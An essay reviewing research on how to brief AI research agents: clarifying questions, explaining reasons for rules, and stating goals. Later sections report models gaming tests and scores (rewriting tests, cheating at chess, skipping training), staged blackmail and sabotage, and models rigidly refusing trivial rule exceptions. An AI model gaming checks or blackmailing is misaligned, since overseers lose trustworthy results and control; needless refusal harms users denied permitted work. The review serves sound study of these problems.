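Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which agents could question a simulated user. Every task was missing some information. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions, with the first coming on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, starting about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an over-asker, which is a little odd because every task had gaps, though some were harmless. In the prompt, they warned the agents that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it, although they describe the sessions as unscripted. Without that warning, the agents would probably have asked less.

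An earlier study, *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), reported similar results. Its six models almost never asked about incomplete bug reports unless their instructions encouraged it. *Ambig-SWE* then gave each model either a full report or a vague summary, and checked whether it asked questions only about the summaries. Claude Sonnet 4 got this right 74% of the time under a neutral prompt and 89% when the prompt described questions as critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. Under the stronger prompts, Llama 3.1 70B asked almost every time, whether or not anything was missing. These models are now old, so the rates are mostly of historical interest.

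The finding about what made the models' questions useful may have held up better. The Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. They asked about four questions per task, while Qwen 3 Coder asked six and got only slightly more information. The best time to ask may therefore be a few steps into the work, once the agent has looked around but before it has built anything.

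Noticing a gap and asking a good question are also separate skills. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a set of 211 search questions with built-in ambiguities, such as a description that fits several films. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but when it asked, it resolved the ambiguity and moved on 89.5% of the time. MiniMax-M2.7 asked about nine times as often, but resolved the ambiguity and moved on only 60.7% of the time. When the researchers reminded agents that a question might be ambiguous, the agents' average score for detecting ambiguity rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, but correct final answers rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

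Agents that searched and then asked got past 93.4% of the ambiguous steps, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed straight away and 51.9% for those that searched repeatedly before guessing. Tao and colleagues think the repeated searchers had often seen several candidates that fitted and just kept looking. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of asking, because the agents chose when to ask and the simulated user always had a clue that resolved the ambiguity. Still, it could be useful to tell the agent in the brief to ask when its searches keep turning up several answers that fit.

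The newest models may instead ask too readily. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made an assumption, and that it sometimes stops when the user expects it to continue, but gives no figures. If an agent running overnight asks a minor question at eleven and waits for an answer, it gets nothing more done until morning.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* suggests telling the agent to stop only if the scope changes significantly, something concretely blocks it, a decision belongs to the user, or the next action is irreversible or destructive. Otherwise it should make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and carry on. Developers can also add a tool that lets the model ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

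A brief that lets the agent proceed should name the few choices where waiting for an answer is worthwhile. Training on the wrong data, for example, is reversible, since the agent can train again, but it can still use up the night's computing time.

### Finding the gaps before the run

Many gaps are easiest to fill while the asker is still at the keyboard. Anthropic's field guide to Claude Fable 5, written by Thariq Shihipar in July 2026, describes several ways to find them. These methods come from his own programming work, and the guide reports no tests of them.

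In an **interview**, the agent asks the asker one question at a time, starting with those whose answers would change the design. In the mathematics example, it might ask whether it may use another model's solutions, or how large a gain would matter. SWE-Clar and IDRBench both support asking questions before the work starts, though neither tested this format. Simulated users gave most of the answers in those studies, but when two people answered the questions for ten IDRBench tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 71.3 to 76.8.

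An interview can only draw out what the asker knows. For unfamiliar subjects, Shihipar asks for a "blind spot pass", in which the agent researches the subject and explains what the asker hasn't considered. None of the experiments above tested this.

After the questions in SWE-Clar, Li and colleagues had a separate copy of each agent explain the requirements. When an explanation was correct, the software met that requirement 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34% to 68% when it was wrong. Someone who has an agent restate the task could therefore catch some misunderstandings early, such as a plan to filter a stronger model's answers instead of the small model's own. Li and colleagues didn't let clients correct the explanations, so we don't know how much that would have helped. Some agents also explained a requirement correctly and then failed to implement it.

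The agents that Stoisser and colleagues tested rarely mentioned the ambiguities they had noticed, but asking an agent to list its assumptions might reveal them. *Waypoint* (2026), a study of planning with coding agents, cites evidence that users can steer and check an agent better by editing its steps and assumptions than through ordinary conversation.

Shihipar asks for a plan that opens with the decisions the user is most likely to change and leaves routine work to the end. The evidence on whether reviewing plans helps is mixed. *Waypoint* also cites a finding that reviewing a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust. Engineers using one deployed system approved 82% of the plans, but that figure doesn't show how carefully they read them. Some of *Waypoint*'s own participants assumed that the agent had followed the plan, and they checked its code less closely.

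Plans may also be weakest on constraints and checks, which the asker most needs to review. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared agents' work with lists of points that a good plan should cover. Claude Code covered 79.7% of the points about where to make a change, 64.5% about how to make it, and 41.6% about constraints and checks. In the mathematics example, a plan might include the right folder and training script but omit how the agent will keep test problems out of the training data, and a reviewer who checks only what the plan contains would not notice.

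Some gaps in the brief appear only once the work has begun. Shihipar therefore has the agent keep a file of notes during the run. If the agent has to depart from the plan, it picks the conservative option, records the change and keeps going. The asker can later see from the notes which guesses the result depends on.

### When a question is worth the interruption

In IDRBench, letting agents ask questions raised the score in 74.4% of cases but lowered it in 19.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost per report rose from $0.99 to $2.22. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, hypothesizes that people become less attentive as requests accumulate. It suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start.

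*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of whether to ask as a calculation. The agent estimates how well its best action would turn out if it chose now, and how well its best action would turn out on average if it chose after hearing the answer. The difference is the value of the question. The agent asks only if that value is greater than the burden of asking.

Suppose an agent is 70% sure which of two folders holds the clean data. A run on the right folder is worth 10 units to the asker, and a run on the wrong one is worth nothing. If the agent starts now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7 units. If it asks first, it can expect 10, so asking adds 3 units. It should ask if the interruption takes away 1 unit of value for the asker, but not if it takes away 5. If the agent were 98% sure, asking would add only 0.2 units. If it were 70% sure but the run were a quick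 trial worth 1 unit instead of 10, asking would add 0.3.

In the experiments, a language model estimated these probabilities itself and predicted the likely answers to each question. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question. The tasks were guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, all much shorter than a research project.

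Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, which doesn't fit an overnight run. A question takes about a minute while the user is at their desk. After the user has gone to bed, the agent may wait hours for an answer, unless it has other work to do in the meantime. The answer is also usually most useful before the agent has built anything on a guess, so there are two reasons to ask early.

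The calculation covers only the possibilities that the agent has thought of. If it has never considered that the asker might forbid other models' solutions, it will see no value in asking about them, however much the answer matters. The asker has to state a rule like that without waiting to be asked.

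## Does explaining the reason for an instruction improve the work?

A brief can state a rule, such as a ban on other models' solutions, with or without the reason for it. Anthropic recommends giving the reason, and there are good arguments for doing so. But there is little direct evidence that it helps, and a reason can sometimes do harm.

### What Anthropic recommends

In *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic prefers an instruction that bans ellipses and mentions a text-to-speech engine to one that just says "NEVER use ellipses". Its only comment on the difference is "Claude can generalize from the explanation."

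Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering* (2025) has a similar pair. It replaces "NEVER use bullet points" with a short explanation that the user finds flowing prose easier to read and bullet points too formal for casual learning. Anthropic recommends explaining the purpose or audience, why a constraint exists, how someone will use the output, or what problem it should solve. Only the reason for a constraint is a rationale in the strict sense, since the others describe the larger goal.

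In the "Give the reason, not only the request" section of its guide to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic writes that the model "tends to perform better when it understands the intent behind a request", because it can then connect the task to relevant information without having to infer the intent. The advice applies especially to long-running agents that draw on several streams of work. The section's template begins "I'm working on [the larger task] for [who it's for]" but, despite the section's title, has no place for the reasons behind individual rules. Someone could fill it in completely for the mathematics example without explaining why the agent should run three seeds.

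Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* comes closest to estimating how much giving a reason helps. It offers developers a block of instructions for agents that stop too early or ask permission for work the user has already requested. The block begins by telling the model that the user is not watching and cannot answer questions, so asking will hold up the work. Anthropic says this opening accounts for much of the block's effect and recommends keeping its wording, but gives no figures.

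The same guide also includes a case where an explanation adds little. It gives a full paragraph on what "mannered prose" is and why it irritates readers, then adds that "Please remove all mannered prose" tends to work too. This is probably because the model's training data already includes many complaints about flowery writing, whereas the fact that a particular user has gone to bed has to come from the prompt.

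### How a reason could help

A rule usually covers only the cases its writer thought of. The ban on ellipses doesn't cover arrows, emoji or tables, which a speech engine may also read badly, but an agent that knows about the engine can avoid them. A researcher might tell an agent to save the model every 500 steps because the cluster sometimes stops jobs without warning. The agent then has reason to save its notes and partial results too. Giving a reason should therefore improve the guesses an agent makes about the user's wishes, which Anthropic's field guide describes.

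A model can also generalise too far from a reason. Anthropic warns that the block about the absent user may make Claude Fable 5.1 less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. The developer wanted to prevent needless requests for permission, but the user's absence is just as good a reason to skip useful questions.

A reason can also show where a rule does not apply. "Train on at most 20,000 examples, because larger jobs have timed out" lets an agent with a faster script reconsider the limit. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) illustrates a simple test of this kind of judgement with a ban on shoes in an apartment, introduced to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose, while a barefoot visitor with very dirty feet follows the wording but defeats the purpose. In earlier experiments of this type, language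 models' judgements correlated very highly with people's, so models can probably use a purpose when someone states it.

Models can apply a rule rigidly when they aren't told its purpose. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) compared 13 language models with 303 people on ten everyday policies. In one scenario, a friend asks for flour and says not to pay more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. More than 92% of people would buy it, while the models usually refused. Most people also approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted radius but rejected one 15 miles outside it, whereas the models often treated small and large violations alike.

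Prompting the models to reason more made little difference. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the average gap between GPT-4o-mini's refusal rates and those of humans from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points, and telling models to apply an ethical theory mostly gave them new arguments for refusing. These models are now old, and newer ones may be more flexible. DiSorbo and colleagues also didn't test whether adding the reason for each policy to the prompt would narrow the gap, though it might.

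Reasons are useful because they let an agent adapt an instruction to the situation, but this is risky when a rule should have no exceptions. Suppose a brief tells the agent not to open the test problems "because training on them would inflate the score". The agent might decide that looking at their format would not inflate the score, open the file, and then shape its training data to match. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strict obedience may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many other people. A brief can give the reason and still rule out exceptions, for example by adding "Do not open the file for any purpose. If you think you need it, stop and explain why."

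A wrong or incomplete reason can cause similar trouble. If the asker bans a folder "because it contains duplicates" but forgets to mention that it also contains solutions from another model, an agent may remove the duplicates and use the folder. A ban with no reason would have kept the agent out. If a reason is only one of several, the brief should say so.

When two rules conflict, their reasons can help the agent decide which one matters more. If an agent's budget doesn't cover both three seeds and three different models, it has to cut something, and instructions without reasons give it no basis for deciding what to cut. In one suggestive experiment, McMillan (2026), *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told Claude Code to begin every function with a fixed comment and explained that an internal audit system required it. In some sessions, a second file contained instructions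 to keep functions clean and readable and to leave out such comments. The contradiction had no detectable effect on compliance with the comment rule. The stated reason may have helped that rule prevail, but McMillan gave it in every session, so the experiment can't show whether it did.

Finally, explaining the reason for an instruction can point the agent to useful background. An agent told only to "run three seeds" has little cause to open last month's training logs. If the brief adds that the expected effect is about as large as the variation between seeds, the agent has cause to look for logs that record that variation.

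### What the reason changes when the plan fails

A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples, so runs with different seeds end with slightly different scores. Suppose the asker expects self-training to raise the mathematics score by 2 points, and scores in earlier runs had a standard deviation of 2 points. One agent's brief says "Run three seeds." Another agent's brief adds "because the effect we expect is about as large as the variation between seeds."

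The uncertainty of an average is its standard error, σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and n is the number of runs. With a standard deviation of 2 points and three runs, the standard error is 2/√3, or about 1.2 points. A 2-point gain would be about 1.7 standard errors, which is only moderately convincing, but the asker has accepted that.

Now suppose that the three trained models' scores have a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard error is 4/√3, or about 2.3 points, which is more than the expected gain. The agent given only the rule has followed its instructions. It should report the average and the spread, but the brief doesn't require it to do more. The agent given the reason should recognise that three runs no longer give the precision the asker planned for. Restoring that precision would take 3 × (4/2)² = 12 runs.

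The agent shouldn't start all twelve immediately, because three runs give only a rough estimate of variation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is from about half to about six times the measured value, so a measured value of 4 points is only just inconsistent with the 2 the asker expected. A sensible agent would add a few runs and recalculate.

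The agent also has to stay within the limit of twelve GPU-hours. If each run takes two hours, only six fit, and the standard error falls to about 1.6 points if the standard deviation stays at 4. The agent should then report that the experiment can't reliably distinguish a 2-point gain from chance. If it had planned to spend some of those hours on a second model, more seeds would be a better use of them, given the reason for the instruction.

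Even when given the reason, an agent could keep adding seeds until the average looked convincing, which would lead it to find gains too often even if the training did nothing. The brief should therefore say that the number of runs may depend on the spread of the scores but not on whether the gain looks good.

Much of this reasoning is standard statistics, so a capable agent might do it without any explanation. But it couldn't work out how large a gain the asker expects. "Run three seeds, because we want robust results" contains a reason but adds almost nothing the agent doesn't already know. "We expect a gain of about 2 points, and scores in earlier runs had a standard deviation of about 2" would be more useful, even though it isn't phrased as a reason.

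### Tests with and without the reason

A fair test would give the same agents the same tasks and instruction, but include the reason in only half the runs. No known test has done this with research agents. The closest evidence comes from Weston and colleagues, who warned their agents to widen their ranges because the simulator might be wrong. The warning changed nothing even with that reason, but they didn't try the instruction without it.

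*Why AI Agents Ignore Your Instructions* reports a small test of a coding agent by Inferal, a company that runs much of its daily work through Claude. Inferal asked Claude Sonnet to make a commit (a recorded set of changes to code) and presented the rules in six different ways, with nine or ten runs for each. One version explained why each rule mattered, and another cut the instruction file to three bare rules.

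| Rule | Ordinary files | Rules with reasons | Three bare rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the company's version of a standard command | 20% | 11% | 22% |
| Start the message in the required format | 30% | 78% | 100% |
| End the message in the required format | 30% | 67% | 100% |
| Use the present tense | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Fix only one problem per commit | 100% | 67% | 44% |

Inferal concludes that explaining the rules didn't improve adherence, although compliance with the format rules more than doubled. There were too few runs to tell whether explaining helped. The largest gain was from three of ten runs (30%) to seven of nine (78%). By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and this was the most favourable of five measures. The explained file may also have had a different layout from the ordinary ones, which split the rules between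 two documents.

The three rules given without reasons did better on format than the explained ones, so reasons were not necessary there. Reasons also can't be the only cause of the worse results on the one-problem rule, because the version without them did even worse.

Inferal then gave Claude a 400-line instruction file and asked it to break the rules outright. Claude recognised and refused every violation, whether or not the file gave reasons. Because it already scored 100% without reasons, this experiment couldn't show any benefit from explaining.

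*anthropic almost zeroed out agentic misalignment in claude* (2026), a personal blog post, addresses this question directly by comparing an instruction with and without its reason. Models had to set an option that turns off coloured text whenever they ran a command, and some versions of the instruction explained that the colour codes waste tokens. The post reports that models left out the option less often when given the reason, but it provides no data or method, so it is little more than an anecdote.

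Two experiments on related questions found little or no effect. In *No Need for Explanations* (2025), models saw wrong and correct answers to mathematics problems side by side. Some prompts also included written explanations of the mistakes. The models then wrote explanations of their own, and human reviewers rated 100 from each type of prompt. Including explanations in the prompt changed the average rating by only 0.03. The models could apparently identify the mistakes by comparing the answers. An instruction rarely comes with such a comparison, so this is weak evidence about briefs.

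*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether reasons help a model stick to a moral judgement when a user disagrees. The researchers inserted a verdict into the conversation as if the model had already given it, either alone or with a rationale the same model had written. When the verdict was on the majority side and the user disagreed fairly confidently, the rationale reduced the effect of the pressure by an average of 3.1 percentage points across nine models, and by 6.3 points among the five that the pressure affected most. But the rationale seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly less steady. Reasons may therefore make some models a little more consistent, though sticking to one's own verdict is different from following someone else's instruction.

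### The cost of extra words

Every reason makes the brief longer, and Anthropic's 2025 guide warns that longer prompts aren't always better. The added text costs little, though. Suppose the reasons in a brief add 1,000 tokens and the agent works for 104 turns, as in the training run that Rank and colleagues described. If the scaffold shows the model the whole text every turn, the model reads 104,000 extra tokens. Anthropic charges $0.25 per million tokens for text that Claude Fable 5.1 rereads from its cache, so this would cost about three cents.

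A more serious worry is that long explanations might make the agent overlook the rules. Inferal's three-line file supports this worry for message format, but McMillan's much larger study doesn't. Across 1,650 sessions, he varied features such as the length and layout of the instruction files and counted how often the agent added the required comment. Increasing the length from 25 to 500 lines had no detectable effect, and a further analysis favoured no effect. The study could have missed a smaller loss, since it had only a 70% chance of detecting a 10-point change due to length.

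The required comment was very easy to understand, so longer files might reduce compliance more when the rules are complicated. Explaining why the comment was required didn't guarantee compliance. Within a session, the odds that the agent followed the rule fell by about 5.6% on average with each further function it wrote. McMillan describes most practical advice about such files as untested, and the advice to explain rules seems untested too.

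### Training models on explanations

Researchers have tested explanations more thoroughly in training than in briefs. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from taking unethical shortcuts in staged situations. The situations gave the model a goal and a chance to pursue it by using blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the chance 22% of the time.

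The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted similar temptations, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated examples under extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its ethics and values, and removed those instructions before training. The best set of examples reduced the rate to about 3%. They repeated some of the comparisons with equal numbers of examples and got similar results, so more data alone doesn't explain the improvement.

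The quality of the explanations seems to have mattered a great deal. Another set of examples showed Claude advising users about their own ethical dilemmas. As a last step in preparing these examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants it to have. A model trained on the answers without this rewrite still misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less often than before training.

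DiSorbo and colleagues also trained models on human answers to their policy questions, using yes-or-no decisions for some versions and full explanations for others. The table shows the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points.

| Model | Before this training | Trained on decisions | Trained on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 |
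| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 |

GPT-4o improved more with explanations, even though it had only 50 of them for each scenario, compared with 303 decisions. Gemini did better with the decisions alone, so the claim in the paper's abstract that explanations were critical holds for only one of the two models. Explanations did help both models on scenarios they had not trained on, where the gaps were 23.6 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for Gemini, well below where they had started.

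These studies are only indirect evidence about briefs. Training changes a model in ways that last into later tasks, but a reason in a brief affects an already trained model only while it remains in the context window. The models in these studies also learned to write out explanations, while an agent only reads the one in its brief. And the explanations concerned blackmail and shirt returns, which may have little in common with choosing seeds. Kutasov and colleagues show that a model can learn something more general from explained behaviour than from behaviour alone, but that doesn't mean every rule in a brief needs an explanation. A model that has learned to think about why rules exist might need fewer explanations.

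### When a bare rule is better

Rules that software can enforce seldom need explaining. Microsoft (2026) advises developers to replace a list of formatting preferences with the command that applies them, and to keep a written rule only if no tool can enforce it or the model needs it before choosing an implementation. In the mathematics example, a script that rejects any training file containing test problems would protect the result better than a paragraph explaining why contamination is bad.

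Simple formatting rules often don't need a reason either. If the asker wants scores to one decimal place, the agent doesn't need to know that the journal prefers them that way. An explanation is useful if the agent must also make related choices, such as whether to report a difference that disappears after rounding.

People sometimes use capital letters instead of giving a reason. In Inferal's test, putting the instruction at the top of the file with strong formatting raised use of the company's command from 20% to 44%, but the 44% was only four of nine runs. Anthropic warns that forceful wording can make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use tools too readily, and suggests ordinary phrasing instead. Emphasis can make a rule harder to overlook, but it doesn't help the agent decide what to do in an unexpected case.

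Some rules, such as a ban on deleting the original data, should hold whether or not the agent agrees with the reasons for them. In the brief, each of these rules needs clear wording and an instruction about what to do if the rule blocks the work. Explaining the reason is optional, and a technical safeguard is better than either a rule or a reason.

Sometimes the asker doesn't know the reason. A lab may have used the same answer filter for years because a former colleague chose it. If the asker invents a plausible reason, the agent could drop the filter when that reason no longer seems to apply. It is safer to write "Keep this filter. I don't know why we use it, so tell me if it causes problems."

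## Does stating the larger goal stop an agent from chasing the wrong target?

An agent usually can't measure its progress towards the larger goal. In the mathematics example, the lab wants to decide whether to pay for human-written solutions, but the agent works with a score, the share of test problems that the small model solves. Explaining what the score is for might stop the agent from chasing it for its own sake. In experiments, telling agents not to game a score reduces the gaming, sometimes by a lot, but rarely ends it. Very few experiments have tested a statement of purpose by itself.

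### How a score replaces the question

A score can stand in for a question only while the two move together. If the small model scores higher after training, several things may have contributed:

measured gain = real gain in mathematics + gain from better formatting + luck + effect of leaked test problems

The lab cares about the first term, but the agent sees only the total, so any increase looks like progress. Formatting can be much easier to improve than arithmetic.

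An agent that runs many experiments can get a high score by luck. Suppose it tries 20 learning rates that make no real difference, and the scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 1.87 standard deviations, or 3.7 points, above the true level. That is nearly twice the 2-point gain the lab hoped for. An agent that reports its best run would be reporting a gain that doesn't exist, without breaking any rule.

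Karpathy's AutoResearch (2026) keeps or discards each change based only on whether the score improves. A person writes the problem statement and instructions in one file, and the agent edits another file that contains the model and its training code. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes, and the score measures how well it then predicts text it hasn't seen.

A loop that keeps only changes that improve the score favours small refinements, even if the agent understands the purpose perfectly. A small edit to working code seldom breaks anything, and its effect often shows within five minutes. A new approach may do worse until someone has tuned it. If a new kind of training data lowers the score by 1 point at first but raises it by 4 once the learning rate is adjusted, the loop discards the data before the agent can adjust the rate. The loop also doesn't reward an experiment that explains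 why the model fails but leaves the score unchanged. None of this matters much if the person only wants a better score.

### Agents that kept tuning one model

*Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi, 2026) applies this kind of loop to an industrial problem at Nokia Bell Labs. Engineers describe faults in a telecom network in tickets. The agents had to build a system that reads a ticket and searches more than 500,000 documents for one about the same fault. The score, Recall@1, was the share of searches in which the top result was correct.

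The company's best system, built by people, scored 0.380. It combined several models, used a language model to create extra training data, and re-ranked the first results. In some campaigns, the agents' documentation mentioned these techniques, but no agent tried any of them. Each of the eight campaigns tuned a single model. The best reached 0.343, well above the 0.251 scored by an older human-built combination of models.

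The agents' choices were often arbitrary. They increased training from one pass through the data to two without looking at how the error was falling, and raised the maximum document length from 256 to 384 tokens without checking how long the documents were. To widen the search, the researchers listed options for data and document format as variables in the code. The agents then explored more, but mostly switched between these options and wrote little new code.

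Every time the software restarted a single agent, it prompted the agent to keep experimenting to improve Recall@1. No campaign tested whether explaining what engineers needed from the documents would change the agents' choices. So although the study shows that agents can ignore good advice about methods, it provides little evidence about the effect of stating the larger goal.

Min and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They studied one task and three models, and the few campaigns differed in several ways at once. The scores are hard to interpret. A single Cursor agent scored 0.343 when the documentation described the human techniques and 0.274 when it didn't, yet it never used the descriptions when it had them. The researchers also warn that newer agents may need less direction.

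### Eleven research streams, run twice

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe the same tendency in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*. They gave an earlier AutoResearch-style loop a written problem statement, and it drifted towards refining its best configuration. They then built a more structured system to study how a simulated four-legged robot crosses a room full of obstacles.

The robot senses obstacles with 64 laser beams, and a trained program called a policy decides how it moves. Every policy trained at the same obstacle density. The researchers wanted to know which training choices would help the robot in denser clutter, so they tested each policy at six densities. Their score gave two thirds of the weight to the three densities above the training level, so a policy that succeeded only in familiar conditions couldn't score well.

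The work ran in eleven parallel streams. Five each began with a known training method, and the other six combined methods, looked for new ones or tuned existing ones. Before training, the agents filled in a card for each experiment with their reason for running it, the result they predicted and what would falsify that prediction. Nobody could change these entries once the experiment had run. Afterwards, the agents added the score, an explanation for it and the next open question.

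The cards made it harder to redefine success after seeing the result. One card required a gain of at least 3 points. The score rose by only 2.6, so the agents recorded the hypothesis as falsified.

The researchers ran all eleven streams twice. In one arm, the agents could consult kkanbu, a store of one researcher's preferences about what makes research worthwhile. It held 54 linked entries, drawn from a series of interviews and twelve convictions the researcher stated. One entry reads, "a score I can't explain mechanistically isn't a real result to me". The agents consulted the store when they chose what to read, designed an experiment, decided what to analyse and picked the next direction. In the other arm, the same kinds of agents made these decisions without it.

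| | With the preferences | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Hypotheses falsified, among completed experiments | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Breaches of the comparison rules found by an audit | 0 | 0 |
| Best trained policy, out of 100 | 88.5 | 91.0 |

Neither arm went back to chasing the score, and the preferences didn't clearly raise or lower the score. The arm with the preferences got the highest score, 92.4, by adding a filter that corrected a finished policy's movements. The researchers list this result separately because it involved no training. They also caution that they used the test densities to pick the best of five filter settings, which could inflate the result.

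The best trained policy came from two failed experiments in the arm without the preferences. The agents first tried to make the policy respond more consistently as conditions changed. It did, but only by becoming less sensitive to obstacles, and the score fell. Giving the policy more capacity and a stronger incentive to avoid obstacles also failed. The agents then traced the problem to the expert program that the policy was learning to imitate, which had never moved sideways in about 8.65 million recorded steps. When they recorded new demonstrations in which the expert braked and sidestepped, the policy scored 12 points above the stream's starting level. A loop that kept only improvements would have discarded the first two experiments, and the explanation would probably have been lost too.

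The preferences did affect what the agents tried. Five experiments in the arm with preferences tried to adapt a finished policy while the robot was moving, and none in the other arm did. Without the preferences, seven streams separately worked out what was wrong with the expert before one of them acted on it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that structure alone prevents drift, but both arms used the cards, so the experiment didn't isolate their effect. The earlier loop is a poor control because the new system also added specialised agents with narrow roles. A different researcher ran each arm, which makes even the effect of the preferences uncertain.

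Agents in both arms also read a description that gave understanding as the larger goal and a higher score as only the test of it. It defined a genuine experiment as one that teaches something about why policies cope with new densities, whether it succeeds or fails. The description may have helped a lot or not at all, and we can't tell which because every agent read it.

The falsification rate is also weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that the agents recorded their failures, which is valuable, but an agent that made rash predictions about dull experiments would also have a high rate. Both arms ran some experiments that only adjusted one setting, such as how randomly the policy explored during training, and only some of these belonged to the two streams reserved for tuning.

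### Telling agents not to game the score

Endless refinement wastes time, but gaming the metric can produce a false answer. Researchers have tested more directly whether prompts prevent gaming, usually by setting a task that no agent can complete honestly. An agent that succeeds at the task must have gamed the score.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in ordinary programming tasks so that they contradicted the written description. In the loosest prompt, they told the agent to follow the description, pass all the tests and leave the tests unmodified. In the strictest, they dropped the demand to pass and told the agent to examine the tests critically, to stop and explain if they were wrong, and not to shape its code to fit them. On short tasks, GPT-5 gamed the tests 92% of the time with the loosest prompt and 1% with the strictest, while o3's rate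 fell from over 85% to 33%. The effect was much smaller in large software projects.

A medium-strictness version included something like a statement of purpose, that a correct implementation mattered more than passing flawed tests. The strictest version left this out, so its success must have come from something else, perhaps the ban or the instruction to stop.

In *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked models to beat a chess engine that was too strong for them. Adding "Please don't cheat" cut o3's rate of gaming from 72% to 12%. Asking the models to win at all costs raised o3's rate from 72% to 76% and o1-preview's from 16% to 41%. Someone who writes "get the best score you possibly can" in a brief may therefore encourage gaming by accident.

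*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for newer models. The table combines these results with those from Zhong and colleagues and from Redwood's chess task.

| Model | Task | Plain or looser prompt | Prompt against gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Short programs | 92% | 1% |
| o3 | Short programs | over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | Large software projects | 66% | 54% |
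| Claude Opus 4.1 | Large software projects | 55% | 50% |
| o3 | Chess | 72% | 12% |
| o1-preview | Chess | 16% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible programming tasks | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible programming tasks | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible tasks on a computer screen | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible tasks on a computer screen | 13.3% | 3.8% |

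The rows show that the same model can respond very differently to similar wording on another task. Claude Opus 4.6 even gamed the screen tasks more often when the prompt warned against it. The prompts differ between tests, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. All these models now have stronger successors, and the rates for o3 and o1-preview are useful mostly as history.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found the same general pattern across a wider range of tasks. The researchers used eight settings, including customer service, sales and programming, and told each model not to use the exploit available in each one. Gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started at a low rate. It almost disappeared in the sales setting but fell much less in programming. The researchers point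 out that people writing real prompts wouldn't know all the possible exploits, so they would probably see a smaller benefit.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) compared three levels of instruction in puzzle games. All five models gamed the task less when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and less still when it explicitly forbade gaming, though the drop was smaller than the researchers had expected. Data tasks are closer to research, and the small reduction that Prasad and colleagues found in them is unlikely to be due to chance, since the interval runs from about 3 to 9.5 percentage points.

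A brief can also define gaming in terms of what the work is for. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) told agents that a passing score without a correct, general solution counted as gaming, and that they should leave a task unfinished if they could pass only by gaming it. Most of the eight models gamed less, but six still gamed sometimes. The agents solved about as many tasks with the instruction as without it, but exchanged about a quarter more messages on average.

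### The few tests of purpose itself

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a research task in which the agent must speed up a training script without changing the model it produces. The agent can game the score by skipping the training. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* describes a small independent test of several prompts on this task, with o3 as the agent.

With the original instructions, o3 gamed the score in all ten runs. Adding a sentence that forbade the obvious shortcut didn't help, and neither did completely rewriting the instructions to make them clearer. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced gaming to three runs out of ten. By Fisher's exact test, a difference that large would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time.

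The experimenter then wrote the request as a message to a helpful colleague, describing a realistic project and explaining that one of the checks was there to protect the model's quality. This was fairly close to a good brief, but o3 went back to gaming the score. An earlier METR prompt about combating Alzheimer's disease also made no significant difference.

These results count against the idea that a worthy purpose is enough, but they come from one task and an old model. The experimenter suspected that o3 had recognised the friendly message as made up. A real purpose, supported by the files and data the agent finds as it works, might be more convincing.

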